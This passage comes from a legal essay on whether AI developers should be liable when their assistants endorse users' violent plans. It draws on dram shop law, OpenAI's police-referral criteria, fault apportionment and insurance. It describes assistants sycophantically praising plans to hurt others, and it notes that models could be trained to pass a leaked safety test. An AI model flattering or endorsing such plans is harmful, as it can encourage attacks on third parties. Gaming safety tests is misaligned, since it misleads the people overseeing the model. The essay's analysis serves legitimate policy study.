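| Not endorsing the plan | $1 | 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Challenging the plan | $3 | 20 per cent | 1 in 67,000 |
| Ending the conversation | $20 | 10 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |
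| Having an employee read it | $50 | 20 per cent | 1 in 4,000 |
| Suspending the account | $500 | 20 per cent | 1 in 400 |
| Contacting someone the user named | $2,000 | 20 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| Calling the police | $50,000 | 50 per cent | 1 in 11 |

The first and last rows would still differ widely even if the figures changed a lot. If withholding praise prevents a tenth of attacks, calling the police can prevent at most ten times as many, but it may burden a harmless person thousands of times as much.

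The assistant can withhold praise without working out whether the man in the hypothetical means what he says, because hardly any harmless user needs to hear that forcing a neighbour off the road would be brave. Challenging him carries slightly more risk, since someone who is only venting may feel lectured and stop confiding. Ending the conversation prevents further bad replies, but it also removes the chance to talk him out of the plan.

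In the earlier illustration, fewer than one flagged user in 1,000 was dangerous. On these figures, that risk would justify having an employee read the conversation but not suspending the account. After review, the share was about one in 15, enough to justify a suspension but not quite enough for a call to the police. If the user were planning to kill several people and the loss were $10,000,000, a chance of one in 100 would justify the call. A referral policy should therefore consider how severe the attack would be as well as how likely it is.

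Contacting someone the user named could endanger that person if the user already distrusts them. Stein-Erik Soelberg lived with his mother, who would have been an obvious person to contact about his state of mind. A message to her might have saved her life or confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI lets adults nominate a contact, but it limits the alerts to concerns about self-harm, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*.

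### What developers say they do

Van Dort (2026) reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's posts in June 2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that when users were planning to harm others, software sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers. The company said it "may" refer a case to the police if the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

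The same document discusses a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might miss the danger and "could subtly reinforce it", and said it was working on an update that would explain the risks of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI published the document after Suzanne Adams's death, but a developer whose assistant praised such a plan today could hardly argue that no one had identified a safer reply.

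Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not called the police because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). She added that the company had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under the new criteria if it discovered it today.

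OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, repeats the new criteria. OpenAI now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The threshold is worded much as it was in 2025, and the larger change is in how much evidence reviewers need. If reviewers want more detail before reporting a user, they can ban the account, and the user can appeal.

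The timing of the change could matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of safety measures that a defendant took after an injury if a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, because admitting it might discourage companies from making improvements. That rule does not cover changes made before the injury, and "several months ago" suggests that OpenAI loosened its criteria before February 2026. The plaintiffs can then ask why nobody applied the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had recently closed for violence. O'Leary did not mention any such check. Rereading those accounts would probably have been a small burden, which makes this a better complaint under Hand's formula than a general demand that OpenAI monitor more people.

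OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that suggests someone is fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The company also plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

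OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. That rate amounts to about one referral a year per million users, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported in 2025. The company published no breakdown by country or outcome (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so outsiders cannot judge whether it reports too many people or too few. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that Canada should ask chatbot companies for openness rather than more referrals. Openness would at least help show whether more referrals are needed.

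A referral to police can harm the user who is reported, as happened in one case that OpenAI cited as evidence of success. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not tell whether the assistant had encouraged him, which matters to him and to anyone deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

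OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can use in later chats. In tests where signs of danger to others were spread across several conversations, safe replies increased by 52 per cent. In separate tests on long single conversations, an update to the model's training increased safe replies by 16 per cent for danger to others and 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

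It is hard to judge from these percentages how safe the model is without knowing the starting rates. A 52 per cent increase could take it from 20 safe replies in 100 to about 30, or from 60 to about 91. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, and this result may be more useful in court. If it holds outside the company's tests, the precaution barely reduces the quality of replies for harmless users, though the summaries still affect their privacy.

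Other developers have published less. The consultant Markus Brinsa writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has not published a threshold for doing so. Google told reporters that its models "generally perform well" in difficult conversations but are not perfect, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*.

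### Safe harbours and paper compliance

Companies would like to know in advance which precautions are enough. Section 106.14 of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Code specifies them for bars. A server's illegal sale does not count against the employer if the employer requires its staff to attend a state-approved training course, the server attended one, and the employer did not directly or indirectly encourage the violation. In *20801, Inc. v. Parker* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court held that the employer must prove the two training conditions, and that the victim must then prove encouragement.

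A bar can prove the training with certificates, without showing that its servers refuse drunk customers. A victim can defeat the defence by showing, for example, that the bar rewarded staff for overserving, but she needs evidence from inside the business to prove it.

Other rules protect defendants based on their conduct rather than their filings. New Hampshire's statute protects a server who was following responsible business practices when he served the drink. Lior explains that California therapists can satisfy their duty to protect by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened victim and the police.

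A safe harbour for developers modelled on the Texas rule would probably reward published policies, staff training and safety tests. If the rule asked only whether a company had a testing programme, it might have protected OpenAI from liability even for its sycophantic update of April 2025. The Texas condition that the employer must not have encouraged the violation would be more useful, since a developer that rewards its model for pleasing users has arguably done so.

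A better rule would base the protection on results. An independent tester could measure how often the assistant endorses violent plans in tests that include long conversations and stored memory, and the protection would apply only if the rate were below a set limit. The tester would have to keep the test conversations secret and replace them often, or developers would train their models to pass that particular test.

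The Texas defence also makes more sense for a bar than for a developer. It distinguishes an owner who took care from an employee who broke the rules. A developer controls its assistant's training, and the assistant is not an employee who can disobey. If the law protects the developer, the victim can sue only the user.

### Whether training and liability reduce harm

Texas's rule is based on the assumption that training works, but the evidence is mixed. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking*, a 2004 review, reports that training modestly changed servers' behaviour but rarely changed illegal sales significantly. Traffic crashes fell significantly after one state made training compulsory. *Development and process evaluation of a web-based responsible beverage service training program* reports that 17 states had compulsory training by 2011. A later analysis of fatal crashes linked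 training laws with a 3.6 per cent fall in the ratio of drinking to non-drinking drivers under 21.

Evidence on violence is thinner. *City-based action to reduce harmful alcohol use* describes four studies of bars in which violence fell, but the effect faded. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a 2019 assessment of earlier reviews, found a high risk of bias in a review that covered server training, mainly because that review did not explain its methods clearly. Sweden's large and lasting rise in refusals suggests that a sustained programme can work, but a certificate from a single course is weak evidence that a bar is safe.

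The evidence for liability itself is stronger. *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 11 studies for the Community Guide, a US programme that assesses public health measures. In the six studies that measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes, dram shop liability was associated with a median fall of 6.4 per cent (range 3.7 to 11.3 per cent). The review put such deaths at roughly 13,000 a year, so a fall of that size would mean more than 800 fewer deaths annually.

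One study examined the effect of lawsuits that families of people killed in crashes brought against two Texas bars in 1983 and 1984. The suits received wide publicity, including in the alcohol trade press. Compared with other states, single-vehicle crashes at night fell by 6.6 per cent after the first suit and by another 5.3 per cent after the second, though the true falls could plausibly have been as small as half a per cent or as large as 11. Another study found that homicides fell significantly where bars faced liability, which is relevant because most cases against developers involve deliberate violence.

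Ten of the 11 studies compared American states over overlapping years, so they are not independent, and states that adopt liability may differ from others in other ways. The two studies of binge drinking found only small falls that could be due to chance, so it is unclear how liability reduced the deaths. Rammohan and colleagues found no study comparing the costs of liability with its benefits, and suggested that insurance might weaken the deterrent. The analysis of drivers under 21 found a smaller effect of 2.4 per cent for dram shop laws, though it used a different measure.

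Most of the research also predates the restrictions that many legislatures have since imposed. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a study that tracked how dram shop liability eroded from 1989 to 2011. Mosher (2011), in *Dram Shop Liability and Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*, writes that damages caps and stricter rules of proof have effectively repealed this liability in some states. He cautions that a new study might not find the same benefit.

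Regulators could enforce the rules instead of leaving enforcement to victims, but only two studies in the review tested stricter enforcement. In Michigan, sales to actors pretending to be drunk fell by 14.8 per cent compared with an area without it. In Washington they rose by 82.6 per cent, although arrests of drunk drivers who had last drunk at the targeted bars fell. Mosher considers the Michigan study much better designed.

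The alcohol research gives some reason to expect developers to respond to liability, but it does not show how many attacks their response would prevent. A lawsuit might change behaviour faster among developers than among bars, because there are far fewer large developers and one change to a model affects every conversation with it.

### What a statute would have to define

A legislature that adapted dram shop law to AI assistants would first have to decide which companies to cover, including whether to cover those that publish models for others to run. It would also have to define the wrongful act. A rule against approving a user's stated plan to injure someone would be easier to defend than a rule against agreeing with angry users.

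The statute would need an equivalent of visible intoxication, such as a plan that an ordinary reader of the conversation would have recognised. Reporting to the police belongs in a separate provision with a higher threshold.

The hardest choice for a legislature would be how to treat causation. Texas relaxed the requirement for victims of drunk adult customers. A legislature could relax it less by presuming that an endorsement contributed to an attack unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would decide many cases, since neither side can usually prove what the user would have done without the endorsement. It is easier to justify if the statute defines the wrongful act narrowly and limits damages, as Illinois does for bars.

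No law or bill in the table takes this approach. It gives their status in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Effect on a stranger whom a user injures |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Little, because its duties mainly concern self-harm and minors |
| Federal AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Introduced in September 2025, apparently not enacted | Probably a product liability claim |
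| Federal RISE Act (S. 2081) | Introduced in June 2025, apparently not enacted | None in most cases, because its shield covers professional use |
| California's SB 813 | Did not pass in 2025 | A harder claim against a certified developer |
| European Union's revised Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | A claim without proof of carelessness if the assistant is defective |

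SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, and its definition is broad enough that ChatGPT may qualify. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must remind users to take breaks if they know those users are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The neighbour in the hypothetical would struggle to sue under SB 243, because praising a plan to hurt someone else does not breach those duties.

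The AI LEAD Act would help him more. It would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service by classifying AI systems as products, and it would create a federal claim for defective design and failure to warn.

The two bills offering protection resemble alcohol law's safe harbours. The RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems to serve clients, if the developers publish specified technical documents. This protection assumes that a trained person checks the output, but the man in the hypothetical had nobody doing that. SB 813, as first proposed, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies a defence in personal injury suits. The value of certification would have depended on whether those bodies tested how assistants behave or only inspected paperwork.

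The White House has also resisted bills that impose duties. Axios reported that it called a Utah bill "unfixable". The bill would have made developers disclose their safety plans.

The European directive favors victims most. It covers software, including AI systems, and lets any injured person claim, whether or not they used the product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, so a developer could not lower it by pointing to the user's crime.

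Developers will have a serious answer, however, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that harmful advice in a health column about applying grated horseradish to the skin did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will argue that an assistant's reply is also information. The victim will answer that her complaint is about the software that generated the reply, which, unlike a printed column, can adapt to what a user confides.

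The directive also takes effect through national laws, and models already on the market remain under the 1985 rules. But developers replace their models often, so the new rules should soon cover most of the assistants Europeans use.

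## How the damages would be divided

A victim who proves that a developer's carelessness helped cause her injury still has to collect her damages. In the neighbour hypothetical, the man who forced the car off the road is the obvious person to pay, but he may well be in prison or hospital with no savings. How much of the $1,000,000 the developer would then owe depends on how the state divides damages between wrongdoers.

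### Four ways to divide the same loss

Nearly every state uses some form of comparative fault. Jurors assign each person at fault a percentage of the blame, and the court reduces the victim's award by her own percentage. A few states keep the older rule that a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Neither rule should affect the neighbour or the cyclist, who did nothing careless.

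Suppose jurors assign 80 per cent of the fault to the user and 20 per cent to the developer. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full sum from either defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. Some states make a defendant jointly liable only if its share passes a threshold. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets the threshold at more than 50 per cent, which in effect means 51 because Texas jurors give whole numbers.

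Under Civil Code section 1431.2, which California voters adopted in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for noneconomic losses such as pain and grief. The table assumes that the victims have $600,000 in economic losses and $400,000 in noneconomic losses, and that the user cannot pay anything.

| Rule | Developer pays if 20 per cent at fault | Developer pays if 51 per cent at fault |
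|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $510,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint liability only from 51 per cent | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California's split | $680,000 | $804,000 |

If the man were rich, the developer would end up paying $200,000 under every rule in the first column, because it could recover anything above that from him. Since he has no money, the developer has to cover his share under joint liability, while under several liability the victims don't receive that share.

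The California Supreme Court has defended the state's split by pointing out that anyone injured by a single penniless wrongdoer also goes unpaid, but here a second wrongdoer can pay. The 20 per cent measures the developer's blame, not how much of the injury it caused. If the man would not have attacked without the endorsement, the developer's carelessness was a cause of the whole loss.

Several liability also weakens the incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example, training an assistant to object to violent plans prevented about 167 attacks a year, each costing $1,000,000. If the training cost $60 million, it would be worth doing, but a developer that paid only a fifth of each loss would save about $33 million in damages and might not do it. Under California's split, the developer would save about $114 million.

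### When the other wrongdoer acted deliberately

Jurors can compare the fault of two careless drivers fairly easily, but they will find it harder to compare a company that trained a model badly with a man who ran someone off the road on purpose. The comparison can also undermine the company's duty, because if the company's carelessness was failing to guard against an attack, a more vicious attack increases the attacker's percentage of fault and so reduces what the company pays.

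Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* prevents this. A defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong must pay the attacker's share as well as its own. In the hypothetical, that would raise the amount the developer owes to $1,000,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

Courts disagree about whether to follow section 14. An Indiana appeal court adopted it in 2012, according to Case Clips (2012), a bulletin of Indiana decisions, but the state's supreme court rejected it a year later. Rucker (2013) explained in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* that Indiana's statute requires jurors to weigh intentional acts along with careless ones, and abolishes both joint liability and contribution. Rucker listed Florida, Kansas and Tennessee among the states that do not let a careless defendant reduce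 its share by blaming a crime it should have guarded against. The Ninth Circuit (2005) noted that Oregon's Court of Appeals had also refused to divide liability between careless and deliberate wrongdoers, in a case where the trial judge had limited one defendant's liability to 4 per cent of the damages.

After one customer stabbed another at a café, a Nevada jury divided the fault as in the hypothetical, with 80 per cent on the attacker and 20 per cent on the café. The trial judge held each liable for the full damages. In *Café Moda, LLC v. Palma*, Parraguirre (2012) wrote for the Nevada Supreme Court that the café owed only its 20 per cent, while the attacker remained liable for the full amount. He thought it unreasonable for a careless defendant's liability to depend on another defendant's state of mind.

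California's courts take the same view, so the figure of $680,000 holds even though the user acted deliberately. In the leading decision, *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (Wiener, 1991), a gunman had attacked Allen Weidenfeller in a San Diego bar's car park, which was poorly lit and had no security. Jurors put 75 per cent of the fault on the gunman, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on Weidenfeller. The bar had to pay 95 per cent of his $122,500 in economic losses and 20 per cent of his $250,000 in noneconomic losses, a total of $166,375. Wiener called it absurd to raise the bar's share of the noneconomic losses to 95 per cent merely because the other wrongdoer acted intentionally. In 2023 another California appeal court followed this reasoning in a suit against a school district that had failed to prevent deliberate misconduct, according to the law firm GMSR.

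Alcohol law gives developers some support for dividing damages with the user. In *Steele v. Kerrigan* (1997), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that jurors must compare the fault of a tavern liable under the state's server statute with that of a customer who assaulted someone. In *Duenez*, the Texas Supreme Court required a similar division between a store and a drunk driver. The store would have owed $7 million of the $35 million verdict if it had been found 20 per cent responsible, and the full amount if it had been found 51 per cent responsible.

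If the widow wins in *Joshi*, Florida's rule may prevent OpenAI from reducing what it owes by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. Florida's legislature changed the rule in 2023 for suits against owners and operators of property, but that change does not obviously cover a company that supplies an assistant.

Section 14 covers a failure to protect, which describes the complaint that OpenAI should have called the police, but less clearly the complaint that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. Yet it would be strange to make a company pay all the damages for keeping silent and only a fifth for encouraging the attack, so a court that accepts section 14 should apply its reasoning to encouragement too.

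A victim can also make a developer pay more than its percentage share of the damages by proving that the developer itself acted deliberately. In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles*, by Chin (2020), jurors found a sheriff's deputy 20 per cent responsible for a man's death. The California Supreme Court held that this percentage did not reduce the deputy's liability for the $8 million in noneconomic damages, because he had committed battery, an intentional wrong. A California court might treat a developer that knowingly aided an attack the same way. Texas makes a defendant jointly liable, whatever its percentage, if it consciously wanted to do substantial harm and acted in concert with someone else to commit certain crimes, including murder and aggravated assault, but hardly any developer would meet that test.

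### Unpredictable percentages and absent wrongdoers

The 20 per cent in the hypothetical is realistic, but jurors can choose very different figures. A California jury awarded $5 million in noneconomic damages to a student whose assistant basketball coach had sexually abused her. The jury put 90 per cent of the fault on the school district and 10 per cent on the coach. The trial judge reduced the district's share to 40 per cent and raised the coach's to 60 per cent, which cut the amount the district owed from $4.5 million to $2 million.

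In *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* (2026), the California Court of Appeal ordered a new trial on how to divide fault because jurors should have been able to consider whether the student's parents were also to blame. The opinion is unpublished, so other litigants generally cannot cite it. It still shows that jurors may blame an institution more than the person who committed the crime, and that a defendant may be able to shift some of the blame to people nobody has sued.

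In California, a defendant that wants jurors to assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit needs substantial evidence that the absent person breached a legal duty. Texas lets a defendant name other responsible people, including an unidentified criminal. OpenAI has argued that the Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about policing, mental health treatment and schools. If California's rule applied and jurors assigned a share of fault to the police, mental health providers or schools, OpenAI would owe less for noneconomic losses, even if the victims could not collect that share.

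### Jurors who blame the assistant

An assistant cannot have a share of the fault, because it is not a legal person and has no money, but jurors may blame it anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested where that blame goes in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). They recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and had each judge two of four stories, for 398 records in total. The stories involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

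Participants first divided the fault among the AI system, its user, the company that ran it and the victim. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, the researchers explained the rules on damages and showed participants how much each party would pay as the participants entered their percentages.

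Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Including people who passed the checks on only one story, 74 participants did so, in 97 records. In 71 of those records (73 per cent), some of the AI's share of the fault moved to the user or the victim once the AI was no longer an option. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

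The 73 per cent figure overstates how readily people shift blame, because it includes participants who scaled up the other three shares in proportion after the AI's share was removed. One had assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, then changed the first three figures to 12, 47 and 41. After allowing for scaling, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift to the victim or user in 26 of 95 records, or 27 per cent. The victim still recovers less money, however, when scaling raises her own share.

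Suppose jurors in the neighbour hypothetical would have put 60 per cent of the fault on the user, 20 on the developer and 20 on the assistant. The next table shows what the developer would pay, depending on where the assistant's 20 per cent went.

| Who takes the assistant's share | Developer's share | Several liability | California's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 40 per cent | $400,000 | $760,000 |
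| Both, in proportion | 25 per cent | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| The user | 20 per cent | $200,000 | $680,000 |

The developer is the most appropriate party to bear the assistant's whole share of the fault, since it trained the assistant and the assistant has no separate interests. A judge could tell jurors to treat the assistant's replies as the developer's own conduct. Courts already do something similar with employees. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two to get 64 per cent, which passed the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint liability.

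The researchers also tested whether jurors would change their findings to get round a rule they disliked, and few did. Of 258 records in which participants learned about a rule with a threshold, only ten crossed it in the last phase, compared with three of 131 in the control group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the victim's award, and called it a "small adjustment". Pooling all four rules, the researchers estimated that learning about a threshold raised the share of findings on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

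They propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, partly because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to trigger it. This would protect victims when a user cannot pay, but not when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

The study applies only indirectly to violence, because all four stories were about unintentional harm. People would probably blame a user who deliberately runs a neighbour off the road more than a careless user. They would probably also blame an injured passing cyclist less than the victim in one story, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. In addition, the participants decided without hearing from lawyers or other jurors.

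### Developers and deployers

The developer in the hypothetical runs its own assistant, but many companies, called deployers, build products on a model that another company trained. In those cases, jurors would have to decide which company's choices made the endorsement likely. The developer may have rewarded agreement during training, and the deployer may have written the product's hidden instructions, added stored memory or failed to read the flags.

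Suppose jurors set damages at $1,000,000 and put 15 per cent of the fault on the developer, 5 per cent on the deployer and the rest on the user. Under several liability, the developer owes $150,000 and the deployer $50,000. Under joint liability, the victims can collect the full $1,000,000 from either company. The two companies would then usually divide the user's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, so the developer would bear $750,000 in total and the deployer $250,000. A California court used this method in 1983, raising two defendants' shares from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 per cent because others at fault could not pay.

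The companies can agree on a different division in advance. Nguyen and colleagues expect them to, and Texas law expressly preserves such agreements. But a contract between the companies does not bind the victims, and a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer is worth little if the deployer goes bankrupt.

From January 2027, a Colorado statute will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination suits over certain automated decisions. The European Union's new directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if they are responsible for the same damage, so a European victim would not have to work out which company caused the defect.

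### Caps and insurance

A cap on damages can affect what victims collect more than the percentages of fault do. Under several liability, the developer would owe the two victims $200,000. Under the Illinois caps, they would collect less than that from a bar for their bodily injuries. Caps make a bar's largest possible loss predictable, which helps it buy insurance. A small deployer could argue for a cap on the same grounds, but the argument is much weaker for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because it can spread the cost of an attack across far more customers.

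Insurance seldom helps a victim collect from the attacker. As Chin noted, California forbids insurers to cover losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, so the man's own policy would probably pay nothing. Insurers can cover carelessness, but an ordinary business policy may not cover a bar or a developer. Standard general liability policies exclude alcohol-related claims against companies that sell alcohol, so bars buy separate policies, many of which exclude or limit claims for assault.

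Insurers can now exclude AI claims in much the same way. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries arising out of generative AI. Whether a developer or deployer has cover therefore depends on its own policy. An insurer that has added the broadest clause could refuse to pay the neighbour's claim. Without that clause, the insurer may have to pay for carelessness it did not account for when it set the premium.

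If the victims prove that a company deliberately helped the attacker, they may be able to collect the full $1,000,000 from it. But California's ban on insuring wilful harm could release the company's insurer from paying, even if the company is otherwise well insured. OpenAI could pay the sum itself, but the victims of a small deployer's product could get almost nothing.
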